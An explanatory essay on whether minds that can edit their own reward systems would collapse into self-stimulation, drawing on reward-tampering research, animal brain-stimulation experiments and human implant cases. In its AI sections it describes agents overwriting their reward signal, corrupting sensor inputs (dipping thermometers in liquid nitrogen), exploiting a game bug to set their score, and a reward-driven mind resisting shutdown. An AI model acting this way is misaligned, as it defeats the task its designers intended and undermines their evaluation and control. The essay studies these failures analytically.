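# Self-administered wireheading: would minds that can edit their own reward systems collapse into self-stimulation?

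## What it means for a mind to wirehead itself

A mind wireheads itself when it deliberately or habitually raises its own reward signal or mood by acting on the machinery that produces it, rather than on the things that normally cause it. People already do this a little with drugs. Digital minds, which run as software and may be either emulations of human brains or AI systems built some other way, could perhaps do it far more easily. For example, an emulated accountant called Ruth remembers and reasons as the original Ruth did, but runs on a computer. One afternoon she finds a control marked "mood" in her program's settings, with a scale from 0 to 100, set at 55. She can move it to 100 and leave it there, without surgery or expense. The question is whether she, or most minds in her position, would do much else afterwards.

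Humans lack such a control because nothing in the brain connects deliberate choice so directly to the mechanisms that produce feelings. In an essay on why organisms and AIs might not wirehead, Tomasik (2014) points out that people cannot consciously update the neural connections that hold their beliefs, so somebody running from a predator cannot decide to believe that she is relaxing on a beach. Similarly, a person can change her mood with music or a pill but cannot set it directly. In an emulation, the level of mood would be a number in memory, or more likely a pattern across very many numbers, and any program with permission to write to that memory could change it. In a mailing-list message to which Sandberg (1996) replied, Eugene Leitl wrote that a "substrate change" (a move from brain to computer) exposes the whole reward circuitry and makes it "extremely straightforward to become a digital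 junkie".

Ruth is hypothetical. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, describes an emulation as a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one particular human brain, and assumes that engineers can build one. Hanson also expects brains to remain so poorly understood that nobody could usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. This is a weaker objection to a mood control than to most redesigns of a mind, because raising one quantity takes much less understanding than rebuilding a faculty. Drugs already lift people's moods, though nobody understands their brains in detail. Running as software does not by itself give a mind access to its own memory. Unless the operators grant Ruth that access or fail to prevent it, she has no more control over her mood than any human has.

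### The quantities a mind could change

What the control would do to Ruth depends on which quantity it changes, and the word "mood" could cover several. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy world that makes two of them easy to see. An agent walks around a grid pushing rocks and diamonds, and at each time step *t* it receives

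*R*ₜ = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

This rule is the agent's reward function. A reward function is a rule or circuit that turns events into a reward signal, which the agent's learning process treats as the measure of how well things are going. One diamond in the goal area gives a signal of 1; if the agent pushes a rock in beside it, the signal drops to 0. In this kind of AI system, the reward function is typically a program running on a nearby machine, so the agent can be close to the source of its own reward.

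A utility function is different from reward. In formal models, it is the ranking of outcomes that an agent uses to choose its actions, and it can refer to things the agent will never feel. Tomasik gives the example of a parent whose utility is her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children. Suppose that using a mood control would raise the parent's happiness by 10, but the resulting neglect would lower each child's by 15. Her utility would change by 10 − 7.5 − 7.5 = −5, so she would leave the control alone, even though using it would increase her own reward. A parent whose utility included only her own happiness would use it.

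The mood set point is the level to which a mind's mood returns after good or bad events, as when somebody who lost her job is about as cheerful a year later as she was before. Wanting, the drive to seek a thing, is also different from liking, the enjoyment of it when it comes. A smoker can crave a cigarette that gives him almost no pleasure. Tomasik writes that electrical stimulation of the brain can produce "pleasurable sensations and/or cravings for more stimulation", and which of these it produces matters for somebody like Ruth. A control that raised only her liking might leave her content and able to get up and go to work, while one that raised her wanting might keep her at the control without making her happy.

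### Three different edits

Wireheading takes its name from one kind of edit, writing a high value directly into the reward signal. In the grid world, the agent would overwrite the rule's output with 1,000 at every step, regardless of what happens to the rocks and diamonds. Every plan that leaves the overwrite in place then earns 1,000*n* over *n* steps, so an agent that cares only about reward has no reason to prefer one of these plans to another, except that some are better at protecting the overwrite or keeping the agent running longer. Its learning process also has nothing left to learn from, because a constant reward carries no information about the world.

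Raising the mood set point works differently, because good and bad events still register. Suppose Ruth's mood rests at 55, finishing a difficult audit takes it to 65, and a quarrel with a friend takes it to 40. If she raises the resting level by 30, the audit takes her to 95 and the quarrel to 70, which is still 15 points below her resting level. In general, if an edit adds a constant *c* to the reward at every step, a plan that lasts *n* steps gains *nc*. Every rival plan of the same length gains the same amount, so the agent's preferences don't change. *what is transhumanism* (2013), a primer reposted on a blog, fits this arithmetic but is weak support. It lists "re-calibration of the pleasure-centers" among future possibilities and adds that mild, sustainable euphoria is already possible for a minority of people.

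The arithmetic works only for plans of equal length, where the constant cancels. A plan that ends Ruth's run early loses *c* for every step cut, so a mind driven by reward would have more reason than before to stay switched on. The arithmetic assumes an agent that compares totals, and human motivation may not work that way, since it comes partly from discomfort. A scale can also have a ceiling. If Ruth raises her resting level to 100 and the control holds it there, neither the audit nor the quarrel can change her mood, and she has in effect written the maximum into the signal. So the control in her settings, as first described, is the classic case of wireheading, while a more modest version would not be.

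A mind could also change which things are rewarding. Ruth might make bookkeeping as absorbing to her as music is now. Her reward signal would still depend on events, though different ones, and she would have as much reason to act as before. In *Superintelligences' motivation*, a mailing-list post about minds that fully understand and control their own workings, Bostrom (1997) asked why a mind that can attach pleasure to any activity would not attach it to one that also serves a practical purpose. This edit puts the mind's aims at risk. Sandberg worried about people who enter bizarre motivational states that seem quite logical from the inside, such as "I *enjoy* chanting primes!" If the newly rewarding thing is as easy as breathing or counting to one, the edit in effect fixes the signal at a high level.

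Everitt and colleagues draw these lines slightly differently. They put interference with a reward function's source code and interference with its output in one class, "reward function tampering", because either can break the link between the agent's reward and the task its designers had in mind. That grouping makes sense for a designer, but we need to separate the cases to ask whether a mind would stop functioning, because a mind that has rewritten its tastes may be of no use to its designers and still be very active.

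### What would count as collapse

Collapse is a lasting state in which self-stimulation displaces what the mind needs to keep going or the aims it had before. People usually picture this happening to humans. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* describes people who stop working, doing maintenance and having children, and even stop caring for their own health.

Some of those signs don't apply well to software. Ruth does not eat, and if a trust fund pays for her hardware she could sit at 100 for centuries without physical harm, so the definition has to include the aims she had before. Hanson, however, expects most emulations to earn wages within roughly a factor of four of what their hardware and utilities cost, and a mind on such wages could not pay to keep running for long after it stopped working.

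A mind can collapse into self-stimulation without becoming idle. Tyler points out in *The Wirehead Problem* that a heroin addict has short-circuited his pleasure centres but still has to find money for the next dose, sometimes through crime. Similarly, a digital mind that worked constantly to guard its setting of 100 would have collapsed just as much as one that did nothing. A weekend at 100 followed by an ordinary Monday is not collapse, because it did not last. If Ruth makes herself love sculpture and gives up accounting for it, she may have lost something, but self-stimulation did not crowd it out. The claim that minds collapse by default is about most minds with access to their reward systems, so a few ruined ones would not establish it, just as the existence of addicts does not show that everyone who can get heroin becomes addicted.

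### How the word came to AI

The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's fiction. His story *Death by Ecstasy* first appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 under the title *The Organleggers*. In it, an investigator is called to a locked apartment in Los Angeles and finds an old crewmate dead with a transformer plugged into the back of his head. The man has apparently starved while a current ran through the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven had a laboratory model in the rats that James Olds and Peter Milner fitted with electrodes in the 1950s.

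Computer scientists encountered something similar before they called it wireheading. In 1983 Douglas Lenat described EURISKO, a program that invented rules of thumb and scored each one for its worth. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest score possible, 999, and Lenat's group could not at first see why. Whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design proposal for benevolent AI, retold the episode as an example of the "wirehead problem", which he used to mean any failure in which an internal indicator of success replaces the goal itself. EURISKO is weak evidence about Ruth, because one of its many rules benefited from a loophole in the scoring without any mind weighing a choice. But the broader definition stuck, and since it doesn't require pleasure, an AI system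 can wirehead in this sense whether or not it feels anything.

The broader sense also made it easy to confuse wireheading with exploiting a badly written reward function. Suppose the designer of the grid world had written the rule to give one point each time a diamond enters the goal area. An agent could then collect points forever by pushing the same diamond out and back in, but the reward process would be working exactly as written, without interference. Everitt and colleagues exclude such "gaming" from reward tampering, a term they reserve for an agent's improper influence on the reward process itself. In Tyler's example, a program rewarded for finding prime numbers would be tampering if it stopped testing numbers and wrote higher values into the counter that records its finds.

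An agent can also tamper with the information its reward function receives, without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of tampering. In another of Tyler's examples, a superintelligence is told to minimise the readings of a set of thermometers, as a way to cool the planet, and it dips the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. The rule that scores the readings is intact and the readings are accurate, but they no longer measure the planet's temperature. Everitt and colleagues also mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score, so even a system that can only output game moves may be able to change its own reward.

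### Three answers

One view is that a mind with that kind of access would collapse by default. Bostrom's post contains the argument for this view. If a mind with complete power over itself is offered a reward for solving a physics problem, and its ultimate goal is to experience the reward, it will see that switching the pleasure on directly is far more efficient. It will also see that it can make the pleasure as intense and as long as it likes, and it would stop caring about the problem. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had given a similar warning.

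Others hold that a mind with any foresight would refuse to wirehead itself. On Yudkowsky's account, an AI that pictures a future in which its goal system has broken down and its pleasure is enormous will respond with "Uh oh", because it judges that future by its current goals, which would hardly be fulfilled. He also argues that a mind that came to value its counter of successes in place of success would have no reason to stop there rather than go on to value the mere belief that the counter is high. This second argument is less convincing than it looks, since a reward-driven system may stop at whichever quantity its learning process reads. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, reaches the same conclusion as Yudkowsky from economic rationality, arguing that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements of utility from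 corruption.

The remaining answer is that the outcome depends on how the mind is built and how access begins. Bostrom concluded that the mind that would abandon physics for pleasure would leave its pleasure centres alone if its ultimate goal were to solve the physics problem, since neither bliss nor a false belief in success would solve it. Tomasik argues that a mind has reason to refuse an edit if it judges the edit by the values it holds beforehand, but if it judges by its later values, it can choose an edit that will make it rate that choice as the best of all possible actions. Tyler adds that judging by present goals is enough only if those goals describe what the mind is really supposed to bring about, rather than a stand-in such as a counter. These are all arguments about designs, and Tyler concedes that there is no rigorous proof that real systems will behave as though their goals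 were stable once they can modify themselves. Tomasik also says he is unsure of his conclusion.

How a mind first encounters stimulation may matter as much as its design, because it can stumble into stimulation it would never have chosen. Tomasik's examples are an animal that happens upon a drug and a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a bulb. So far, Ruth has read the label on the control and considered it at a mood of 55, with her friends and unfinished audits in mind. If a software fault had driven the signal to 100 for an hour before she knew the control existed, she might face the same decision already wanting to feel that way again.

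## Experiments on animals that stimulate their own brains

The discovery that an animal will work to stimulate its own brain began with a surgical mistake. In the early 1950s in Montreal, Peter Milner, a graduate student, was teaching James Olds, a psychologist who knew little about the brain, to implant electrodes in rats. Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that they were aiming for the midbrain, but Olds's first electrode ended up well forward of it. Olds put the rat on a table top and switched the current on from time to time. If he did so whenever the rat was in a certain corner, it kept returning there, and if he picked a different spot, its preference moved to that spot. The rat died before anyone could examine its brain, so nobody knows exactly which tissue the current reached.

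Olds and Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever, and published the results in 1954. According to Norgren, psychologists of the time treated whatever makes an animal repeat an action as a reward, and assumed that reward meant pleasure. The rats therefore became known in popular culture as animals in bliss, although researchers had only seen them press a lever.

### What rats will do for the current

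In the experiments Olds (1958) describes in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, a rat that stepped on a pedal received a weak current through a pair of silver wires in its brain. The current lasted at most half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. With the current disconnected, a rat pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay where it stood to look out of the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. A rewarding current raised the first hour's count to 200 or more, while a punishing one reduced presses to two or three in the whole experiment. With electrodes at the best sites, after the first pulse a rat sniffed in the corners and handled whatever lay in its path until it hit the pedal again. Within a minute or two it was pressing once or twice a second.

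How often rats pressed the pedal depended heavily on the electrode's position. They pressed up to 7,000 times an hour for stimulation in one part of the midbrain, around 5,000 times at the back of the hypothalamus (a small region deep in the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature), 400 to 1,100 times at the front of it, and about 200 times at some sites further forward. In an early survey of 76 electrodes, rats sought stimulation from 36, avoided it from 11, and did neither with the other 29.

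Olds wondered whether rats pressed the pedal only out of some compulsion caused by confinement in a small box, so he made rats run a maze to reach it. They ran as fast as hungry rats running for food. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on the first day, and 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three, although they had felt no current since the day before. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to earn three more at another, and the shock to its feet grew at each stage. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. Olds estimated that the drive was in some cases at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

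How readily a rat pressed for the current, however, depended on its hunger and hormones. One rat pressed three times as often for a current of 10 microamperes when it was hungry as when it was full. Another, which Olds had castrated, pressed for 15 microamperes while an injection of testosterone lasted, but would not press even for 55 as the hormone wore off. Olds concluded that the reward system was divided into parts that serve different drives, such as hunger and sex, and that an electrode stimulated whichever part it was near.

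### Do rats press until they starve?

Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a caption in a psychology textbook, describes some of Olds's rats pressing a lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. In the version most people have heard, the rats keep pressing until they starve to death.

Olds's own long sessions were less dramatic. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for as long as they physically could. In the record that Olds calls typical, a rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But rats with electrodes further forward stopped after a while. One pressed 1,000 times whether it had the pedal for an hour a day or for 24 hours.

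In an experiment published in 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave 14 rats food for one hour a day and offered them brain stimulation during that same hour. Ten rats had electrodes in the hypothalamus and four in the septal area, further forward. Six of the ten hypothalamic rats more or less ignored the food, spent most of the hour stimulating themselves, and starved. The other four kept their weight, as did all four septal rats. The electrodes of the rats that starved lay largely in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that includes fibres from the midbrain's dopamine neurons. The electrodes of the four hypothalamic rats that survived lay more to the side.

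The popular story is based on a real experiment, and the result is striking because nothing prevented those six rats from eating. But the design made starvation unusually easy. The rats had neither food nor current for 23 hours a day, so a rat that spent the remaining hour at the lever had nothing to eat when it got hungry later. Such schedules are dangerous for rats even without electrodes. Rats that can eat for only a short time each day and have a running wheel often run more and eat less until they starve, so starvation on this kind of schedule does not by itself show that an activity is irresistible. Even under these conditions, eight of the 14 rats ate enough.

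Also in 1965, Spies gave food-deprived rats a choice between food and stimulation in a T-shaped maze, and again found that their choice depended on the electrode's position. Panksepp (1967), in *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior*, concluded from these two studies that stimulating the lateral hypothalamus can override the body's other systems of control, though only at some sites. He then tested this by running a tube into the stomachs of four rats, so that every fifth press also pumped in a little water, milk or sugar solution. Two of the rats began to take breaks as their stomachs filled, one after 9 millilitres of milk and the other after 22, although a few free pulses of current brought them back to the lever. The other two did not slow down. One of them took in 59 millilitres of sugar solution, which raised its weight by 21%, and was still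 pressing when Panksepp stopped the session. He found it dead the next morning. This is the closest these experiments come to an animal pressing itself to death in a single session, though Panksepp thought the concentrated sugar might have killed it by drawing water from its tissues into its gut.

The strength of the current also affected whether a rat looked after itself. *Effects of current intensity on behavioral and autonomic heat-loss responses* describes rats that grew hot from pressing. When the experimenters turned the current down, a rat stopped pressing to groom or stretch out, and its temperature fell. When they turned it up, the rat pressed faster and grew hotter.

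In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) gave five hungry rats a choice between one lever for stimulation and another for one or two sugar pellets. They aimed the electrodes at the medial forebrain bundle, where Routtenberg and Lindy's starving rats had theirs. The strongest stimulation was enough to make each rat press at nearly its top speed when nothing else was available, but the rats either preferred the sugar or showed no preference. The most likely explanation for the difference is the pace of stimulation. McMurray and colleagues' rats got one half-second burst per choice and then had to wait five seconds, whereas a rat at an ordinary lever can earn thousands of bursts in an hour. Rats may prefer a sugar pellet to one burst even if they prefer a rapid stream of bursts to a meal. The sample was small,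 but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any access to the reward system beats everything else.

A rat with constant access to the lever can keep pressing for weeks. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) tested one rat for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute and showed no sign of stopping when they ended the test. That is about 42,000 presses a day, which a rat could make in under eight and a half hours at the 5,000 presses an hour that Olds often saw, leaving the rest of the day free. The rat must also have drunk, and it almost certainly ate and slept, because it could not have survived the 20 days otherwise.

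*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2015 study, claims to "unambiguously refute" the idea that stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle trumps the need to eat. The researchers stimulated the bundle on both sides of rats' brains continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight levelled off within one to three weeks and then rose steadily with the current still on. This shows that constant stimulation there need not ruin a rat's health. It doesn't refute Routtenberg and Lindy, because these rats had no lever and received the current whatever they did, so they never had to choose between stimulation and food.

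Drugs have killed rats more reliably than electrodes have. When Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to intravenous cocaine or heroin for 30 days, 90% of the cocaine group and 36% of the heroin group died. But both drugs can poison an animal that eats and sleeps normally, so the death rates don't show how many rats died of self-neglect.

### Wanting without liking

A rat that crosses an electrified grid for a pulse of current to its brain is clearly driven to get it. It is harder to establish whether the rat enjoys the pulse, because rats cannot describe what they feel, as human patients with similar electrodes can.

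*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that started eating when the experimenters switched on the current to its electrode also stimulated itself at a high rate when it got the chance. The obvious explanation is that the current is pleasant because it makes food taste better or produces something like the pleasure of eating. Testing this requires a measure of pleasure other than how much the rat eats, because a rat might eat more without enjoying its food more.

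The neuroscientist Kent Berridge used rats' reactions to tastes to estimate how much they like a food, separately from how much they want it. A rat licks its lips and paws when it tastes sugar water, and gapes and shakes its head when it tastes bitter quinine. Human infants react to the same tastes in similar ways. The experimenter runs the liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat never has to decide to approach or swallow anything, and counts the reactions on video.

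In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein applied this method to rats that ate when their hypothalamus was stimulated. If the stimulation made them eat by making food more pleasant, they should have licked their lips more at sugar while it was on. They didn't, and if anything they showed more of the reactions rats have to bitter tastes. The stimulation made the rats eat food that they seemed to like no more than before, and possibly less. Berridge came to call this drive "wanting", and argued that the brain produces it partly by different means than "liking".

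The experiment proves less about self-stimulation than people often assume, because it measured how the rats reacted to food while the current was on, not how they felt about the current. A rat could dislike the sugar and still enjoy the stimulation. The result does show that we can't simply infer pleasure from behaviour, since stimulation can make an animal pursue something vigorously with no sign that it enjoys it more.

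Some cells in the hypothalamus work differently. *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability* (2021) reports experiments that used light to switch on one type of neuron in mice. The mice went to a water spout to get the light, soon stopped when the laser was disconnected, and drank more sugar solution when it came with the light. Stimulation did not make them drink bitter quinine. The researchers concluded that these cells make sugar taste better. An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, so it could easily produce both wanting and liking, or mainly wanting at one site and more liking at another.

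Brain stimulation can also make animals want something harmful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (2020), researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, in rats. Rats that received the stimulation along with sugar or cocaine came to pursue that reward intensely, and rats that received it when they touched a rod that gave electric shocks came to seek out the rod. Only seven of 29 rats worked much for the stimulation by itself, so it could make rats want what it was paired with even though most of them showed little interest in the stimulation alone.

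Even strong wanting may not last long once the stimulation stops. Panksepp notes in a review that rats pressing a lever for brain stimulation usually give up sooner when the current goes off than rats pressing for food do when the food stops, and that a few free pulses often get them pressing again. He suspected that this was because stimulation rewards them so quickly, so he fed another group of rats directly into the mouth the moment they pressed. Like rats working for current, they learned fast, gave up fast and needed free samples to get started. Some of the seemingly peculiar power of brain stimulation may come from its immediacy, since the rat has no pellet to find, pick up and chew.

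### Mice that press through a shock

Electrodes are too crude to show which cells matter, so newer experiments use optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and activate them through an optical fibre. All addictive drugs activate dopamine neurons, directly or indirectly. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli and colleagues (2015) used optogenetics to test whether this activation alone is enough to bring on the later stages of addiction.

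Their larger study in 2018 tested whether mice would keep stimulating these neurons when it hurt. According to Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018), the mice could press a lever to turn on the light for 40 minutes a day over almost two weeks, and all of them did so eagerly. The researchers then added a brief foot shock on a random third of the presses. About 60% of the mice kept pressing, and the other 40% cut back sharply.

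The two groups of mice had not differed in their earlier behaviour. They had pressed at about the same rate before the shocks began, and they worked equally hard when the researchers required more presses for each burst of light. So how eagerly a mouse sought the stimulation did not predict whether it would become compulsive. The difference between the groups was also stable. When the researchers repeated the test over two months, most of the mice that had persisted at the start still did.

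Pascoli and colleagues traced the difference to a connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, to the dorsal striatum, which helps start actions. This connection had grown stronger in the mice that persisted. When the researchers briefly silenced the cortical neurons, the persistent mice's pressing under shock fell from 73% of its normal rate to 46%. Weakening the connection made the persistent mice stop, and strengthening it in the mice that had stopped made them compulsive. Both changes lasted six days.

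Researchers do not know why the connection strengthened in only some of the mice. The animals were genetically identical, and in Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) the senior author, Christian Lüscher, offered only hypotheses, such as differences in life experience that alter how genes work. The article also cites a clinical estimate that one in five people who use drugs moves from controlled to compulsive use, well below the 60% seen in the mice. The two figures are hardly comparable, because a mouse that accepts an occasional mild shock during a 40-minute session has shown much less compulsion than a person who keeps using drugs after losing a home and a job. The gap therefore may not mean that direct stimulation is more dangerous than drugs.

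For the same reason, 60% is not a rate of collapse. The mice had the lever for under 3% of the day, and nobody tested whether they would give up food, sleep or company for it. The study does show that some animals keep stimulating themselves after it starts to have bad consequences, while others that enjoyed or wanted it equally at first do not.

Changing how the brain handles dopamine may also alter an animal's preference for risk without making it press more for stimulation. *Assessment of Addictive Behavior in Rats with Partial Knockout* (Lebedev, Shabanov and colleagues, 2026) studied rats with a partly disabled gene for the protein that clears released dopamine. Given two pedals, normal rats tended to prefer the one that delivered stimulation after a fixed number of presses, while the altered rats tended to prefer the one that delivered it unpredictably. The altered rats did not press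 significantly more in total. The evidence is weak because the study treated about ten sessions per group as separate observations, and the normal sessions came from only five animals.

### What carries over to a digital mind

Each rat first stepped on the pedal by accident, felt the current, and came to press it again through ordinary learning. It could not consider beforehand what the current might do to its appetite, so these experiments cannot show whether a mind with foresight would refuse. They are better evidence about a mind that has already been exposed, such as Ruth after a software fault has held her at 100 for an hour. Olds's rats learned what the pedal did within minutes and ran for it the next morning. Ruth could remember her life before, ask a friend to remove the control, and think about next year. Nobody has tested whether an urge like the rats' would survive that kind of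 reflection.

The rats also had very little else to do, because the standard box contained only a lever. When McMurray and colleagues added just a second lever and some sugar, stimulation lost its advantage. Ruth has friends and audits as alternatives, but only as long as she still cares about them at the higher setting.

Almost none of these animals could change the strength of the current, but Stein and Ray (1959) let two rats do so. Each of two levers delivered a burst of stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. Over sessions of four and six hours, both rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range below the maximum. This is encouraging if Ruth would use her scale from 0 to 100 in the same way. But Olds's measurements suggest that the rats may have stopped where the side effects began, because a stronger current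 spreads through more tissue, and in parts of the hypothalamus it reaches areas where stimulation is unpleasant. A program could raise one quantity without changing others, so there might be no point on Ruth's scale at which more starts to feel worse.

*On the neural computation of utility* raises the related puzzle of why pulses of current through a wire in a rat's brain produce a signal that the rat treats as extremely important, when nobody would expect similar pulses sent into a computer's processor to give it meaningful data. If such a crude intervention can have this effect, the animal results may understate what a precise edit to a reward system could do.

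On the other hand, Ruth could set her control to 100 and go to work, while the rats had to keep pressing a lever. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, so a rat that left to eat gave up the stimulation, and Routtenberg and Lindy's rats starved because of that conflict. The rats in the 2015 study are a closer match for Ruth because their current stayed on for weeks whatever they did. After a bad start, they ate and gained weight. The match is still imperfect, because a rat's brain may adapt to constant stimulation until it has little effect, whereas a number in memory stays at 100 unless something changes it.

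We also can't infer Ruth's odds from the 60% of mice that kept pressing through the shocks. Those mice shared their genes but not their brains or histories, and something in those differences led some to keep pressing and others to stop. Copies of an emulation could start out identical. If a company ran a thousand copies of Ruth from the same saved state and gave them all the same control in the same circumstances, nearly all of them could do the same thing rather than split 60 to 40.

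## People who controlled electrodes in their own brains

Since the 1950s, surgeons have put electrodes into people's brains, and a few of those people have controlled the current themselves and described what it felt like, which rats pressing a lever can't do. Almost all of them were ill. Most of the evidence comes from case reports, in which doctors describe one or two patients they found unusual. These reports can show that something happens but not how often, because doctors rarely write up patients who had similar electrodes and did nothing remarkable with them.

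### Robert Heath's patients at Tulane

Robert Heath founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1949 and began implanting electrodes in patients' brains the following year. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. Heath's team drilled through their skulls to implant the electrodes, which they left in place for days at first and later for years. He was particularly interested in the septal area. Routtenberg and Lindy's four rats with electrodes there had kept their weight.

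Heath's paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who stimulated their own brains. One had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. José Delgado writes in *Physical Control of the Mind* that this man had a small stimulator for 17 weeks. The patient said the button for his septal area made him feel "good", but the feeling never reached an end point, and he became impatient and anxious. The second patient, who had epilepsy, also stimulated his septal area.

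Heath's best-known patient appears in his papers as B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes him as a 24-year-old with temporal lobe epilepsy and a history of hospital stays for suicidal depression. Heath put electrodes in several parts of his brain and let him stimulate himself with a push-button device for limited periods. In three three-hour sessions, B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times, at most about once every seven seconds, and he protested whenever the staff took the device away. *Wireheading*, a student essay (Taylor, 2012), gives the figure as 1,500 an hour, which is three times too high. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal.

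The experiment was abusive. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to it, so he was hardly free to refuse, and Heath wanted to find out whether stimulation could make a gay man heterosexual. Heath paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with B-19 in a blacked-out room while researchers next door recorded his brain waves. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School’s controversial history of gay conversion therapy* quotes B-19's records, which include a diagnosis of "personality disorder with homosexual behavior and drug experimentation", so his doctors counted his sexuality as part of his illness. Heath also mistreated prisoners. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that he tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA, which he denied for decades, and that his department took on a contract to test psychoactive drugs on prisoners.

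Heath's results are also unreliable. Elliot Valenstein, the neuropsychologist who had let a rat stimulate itself for 20 days, accused Heath of "lack of controls" and of reading what he wanted into his data. The counts of button presses are probably the most trustworthy part, because a hopeful researcher is more likely to misjudge a patient's feelings than to miscount presses. But B-19 had the device for only a few hours at a time, so nobody found out whether he would have given up food or sleep to use it.

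### Pleasure or an urge to press

Heath thought that septal stimulation gave his patients pleasure, and some of what they said supports him more directly than a count of button presses would. When the current reached the septal area of one severely depressed woman, she asked what the researchers were doing and said, "You must be hitting some goody place."

Other evidence suggests that the current could produce an urge without much pleasure. In the summary of his 1963 paper, Heath wrote that patients would stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". The man with narcolepsy illustrates one such reason, since someone who feels close to an end point may keep pressing to reach it. Berridge, whose work on rats separated wanting from liking, has argued that B-19's electrode may have given him more desire than pleasure. On that reading,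 each burst of current made him want another, and his protests when the staff took the device away show how much he wanted it but not how much he enjoyed it.

B-19 probably felt some of each. His reports of warmth and good will sound like real pleasure, though we have them only in Heath's summary. But if the pleasure had satisfied him for long, he would have had little reason to press again seven seconds later. He may also have enjoyed every burst and pressed again because each one was short. The number of presses doesn't show which explanation is right. If Ruth's control worked like the narcoleptic man's button, she might move it to 100, still not quite reach the feeling she wanted, and start looking for a way to go higher.

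Heath also claimed that people "don't self-stimulate constantly" as long as they feel good, and that only depressed people respond strongly. Taylor infers from this that most people would be satisfied with moderate stimulation. If so, Ruth would be fairly safe at a mood of 55 and in much more danger at 10. The inference is weak because Heath made the remark to two journalists, his patients were seriously ill, and he had no healthy volunteers to compare them with.

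### A woman who asked others to limit her access

The clearest human case of collapse followed an operation for pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a region deep in the brain that relays sensations. She had been in pain for more than a decade after an injury and had tried several drugs, according to io9's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*. She also had a history of addiction. Her doctors gave her a stimulator to use when the pain was bad, with a dial to adjust the current, and she soon noticed that it produced erotic sensations.

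Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length. The sensations were strongest when the woman left the current on at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, but these bursts never brought her to orgasm. She kept using the device despite neurological symptoms at the highest setting and several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to make the current stronger. Over two years, she developed frequent anxiety attacks, a sense of detachment from herself, and periods of compulsively drinking fluids, and she became almost completely inactive.

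Unlike a rat, she could see what was happening to her. She sometimes begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Her family eventually pressed her to go to hospital, according to *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank. So an adult who understands that self-stimulation is ruining her life, and who asks for help, may still be unable to stop. If Ruth asked a friend on Monday to take away her mood control and on Tuesday insisted that he return it, her first request would protect her only if he could refuse to give it back.

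Her case also casts doubt on the idea that Ruth, unlike the rats at the lever, could turn her control up and get on with other things. This woman could also have left her stimulator running, but she spent her days adjusting it. The most obvious explanation is that the bursts felt better than the steady current. Ruth would have less reason to keep returning to her control if it had a firm maximum and adjusting it felt no better than leaving it alone.

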